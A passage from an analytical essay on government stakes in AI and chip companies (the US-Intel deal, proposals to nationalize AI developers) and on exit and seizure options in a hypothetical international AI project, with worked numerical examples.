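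These gains ignore the fall in the share price that the new shares would cause. Reuters' *Intel received $5.7b from US government for 10% stake under Trump deal* (2025) quoted Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, as expecting the warrant to "expire worthless". Intel's annual report also describes the warrant as not expected to become exercisable (*Earnings (Loss) Per Share and Stockholders' Equity*). But the warrant can serve its purpose without being exercised if Intel keeps the foundry because of it. In Kogut's theory, a partner buys because the market has grown, whereas this warrant depends on what Intel does.

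Another clause gives the government a less obvious option. Intel put 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released at one share for every $20 the government pays toward a program of secure chips for the military. If the government doesn't make some of the payments, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the remaining shares for free. For every two shares, it can pay $40 and receive both, or pay nothing and receive one. Considering only the shares, it does better not to pay whenever the share price is below $40, as it was when the deal was signed.

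The government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion on November 6, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). The November value was still 2.75 times what the government had paid.

Court papers suggest that Intel had limited freedom to refuse. Stan (2026), in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, reports that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel not to think of the talks as a negotiation. The lawyer accepted that the board could decline, but said this would have consequences he could not predict. The board recorded that the proposed terms were not attractive, and approved the deal two days later. A shareholder who is suing the board and the department calls the deal extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release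 of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

The warrant would raise the government's stake in Intel only to about 15 percent, which is much less than an option to nationalize the company would give it. But the host of an AI project could ask for a similar clause, such as the right to buy more shares at a fixed price if the project moved its computers abroad. The other members could at least see the clause and demand something in return.

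However, a government that holds a written option may later change its terms. Intel warned its shareholders that the Commerce Department alone can change their agreement to comply with new federal laws. It also warned that government ownership might hurt its business abroad, which brought in 76 percent of its revenue in 2024. An AI project that sold its services worldwide could have the same problem if customers thought one government controlled it.

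### The debate about nationalizing AI developers

In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take shares in the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part in the plan.

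Others want public ownership because they consider AI dangerous. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy because they spent years calling Democrats socialists.

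Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the United States should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide that the companies are not financially viable, because their laboratories would still be valuable to society. Suppose a laboratory is worth 100 to the public. A government that pays the market price has no reason to buy it when investors value it at 150, but gains 60 by buying it if its market value falls to 40. Kogut found the opposite pattern, in which purchases followed unexpected growth, but the proposal fits the theory that a sale creates value when the two sides value the asset differently.

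A government that can take shares in its own AI developers does not need an international project to get an option on advanced AI. Leicht expects the United States to pursue such "soft nationalisation" through shareholdings and close ties between AI laboratories and US intelligence agencies. This would further reduce what the United States could gain from the option an international project offers.

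Countries without a leading AI developer have nothing comparable to nationalize at home. American public ownership would give them more reason to fear exclusion, so they might be more eager to join a project of their own, mainly for protection.

### A right to leave as insurance

A country may value an option to leave a project more than an option to seize it. The international law scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that withdrawal clauses work like insurance, because a government that can leave if a treaty turns out badly is more willing to join and may accept stricter obligations.

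Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, made a related argument about temporary treaties in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). Governments that do not know how a treaty will divide the gains can sign for a limited period and renegotiate when they know more. Her example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had a 25-year term until its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

Suppose a country pays for its share of an AI project in two installments of 5. After the first, it learns whether the share is worth 25, which has a one in three chance, or nothing. If it must commit to both installments, it loses 10 − 25/3 = 1.67 on average, so it refuses to join. If it can leave after the first, it pays the second only when the share is worth 25 and gains (25 − 5)/3 − 5 = 1.67 on average, so it joins.

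A member's right to leave the project is an option to abandon. It would also be a call option on the model if the member could keep the model after leaving, so the exit clause should require a departing member to give up its access and delete its copies. The other members may find it hard to check that it has done so. A long notice period would help, because they could train a better model before the member left.

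Leicht is more worried about members leaving too easily. The United States could tempt an ally away from a middle-power project by offering data centers and exemptions from export controls. Leicht therefore suggests that members irreversibly commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure, so that a member that withdrew early would lose what it had put in.

Too strict a commitment would keep out cautious countries like the one in the example. A compromise is to let members leave before each large installment, while the project keeps what they have already paid. The country in the example would still join on those terms, because the example already assumes it gets nothing back when it leaves. Its partners would have to plan for the possibility that it never pays the second installment.

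### Signs that a state wants the option

A government is unlikely to admit that it wants to be able to seize a project, but its demands in the negotiations may suggest it. Each demand can also have an innocent explanation:

| What the government does | Why it would help with a seizure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on hosting computers even where power is expensive | Puts more within its reach | Jobs, tax revenue, secure government work |
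| Resists shared shut-off switches | More would survive | Fear of accidents or blackmail |
| Demands a complete, usable copy of the weights | It would not need the others to unlock the model | Protection against losing access |
| Wants its own citizens in the main operating jobs | It could run the site alone | Training and security |
| Wants compensation based on original cost | Lowers the price if the value rises | Simpler accounting |
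| Refuses outside courts or arbitration | Lowers the penalties | A general policy on sovereignty |
| Accepts a small share in return for a large site | It has less of its own to lose | Shortage of money |

The last of these follows from the rule above, since a host with a smaller share needs less of the project to survive. Chi and McGuire similarly predicted that a partner company with a call option would bargain for a smaller initial stake.

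One sign alone is weak evidence of the motive. Suppose 20 percent of governments have the motive, and 80 percent of those would resist shared switches, compared with 40 percent of the others. If a government resists, the chance that it has the motive rises from 20 to 33 percent. A second, independent and equally informative sign would raise it to 50 percent.

The other members could learn more about a prospective host's motives by promising it extra computing time if it let them put the computers somewhere else. A country that only wanted to use the computers should accept, as long as it trusted the promise. A country that refused might be planning to seize them, or it might only want to make sure that nobody could cut off its access, and the two motives would be very hard to tell apart.
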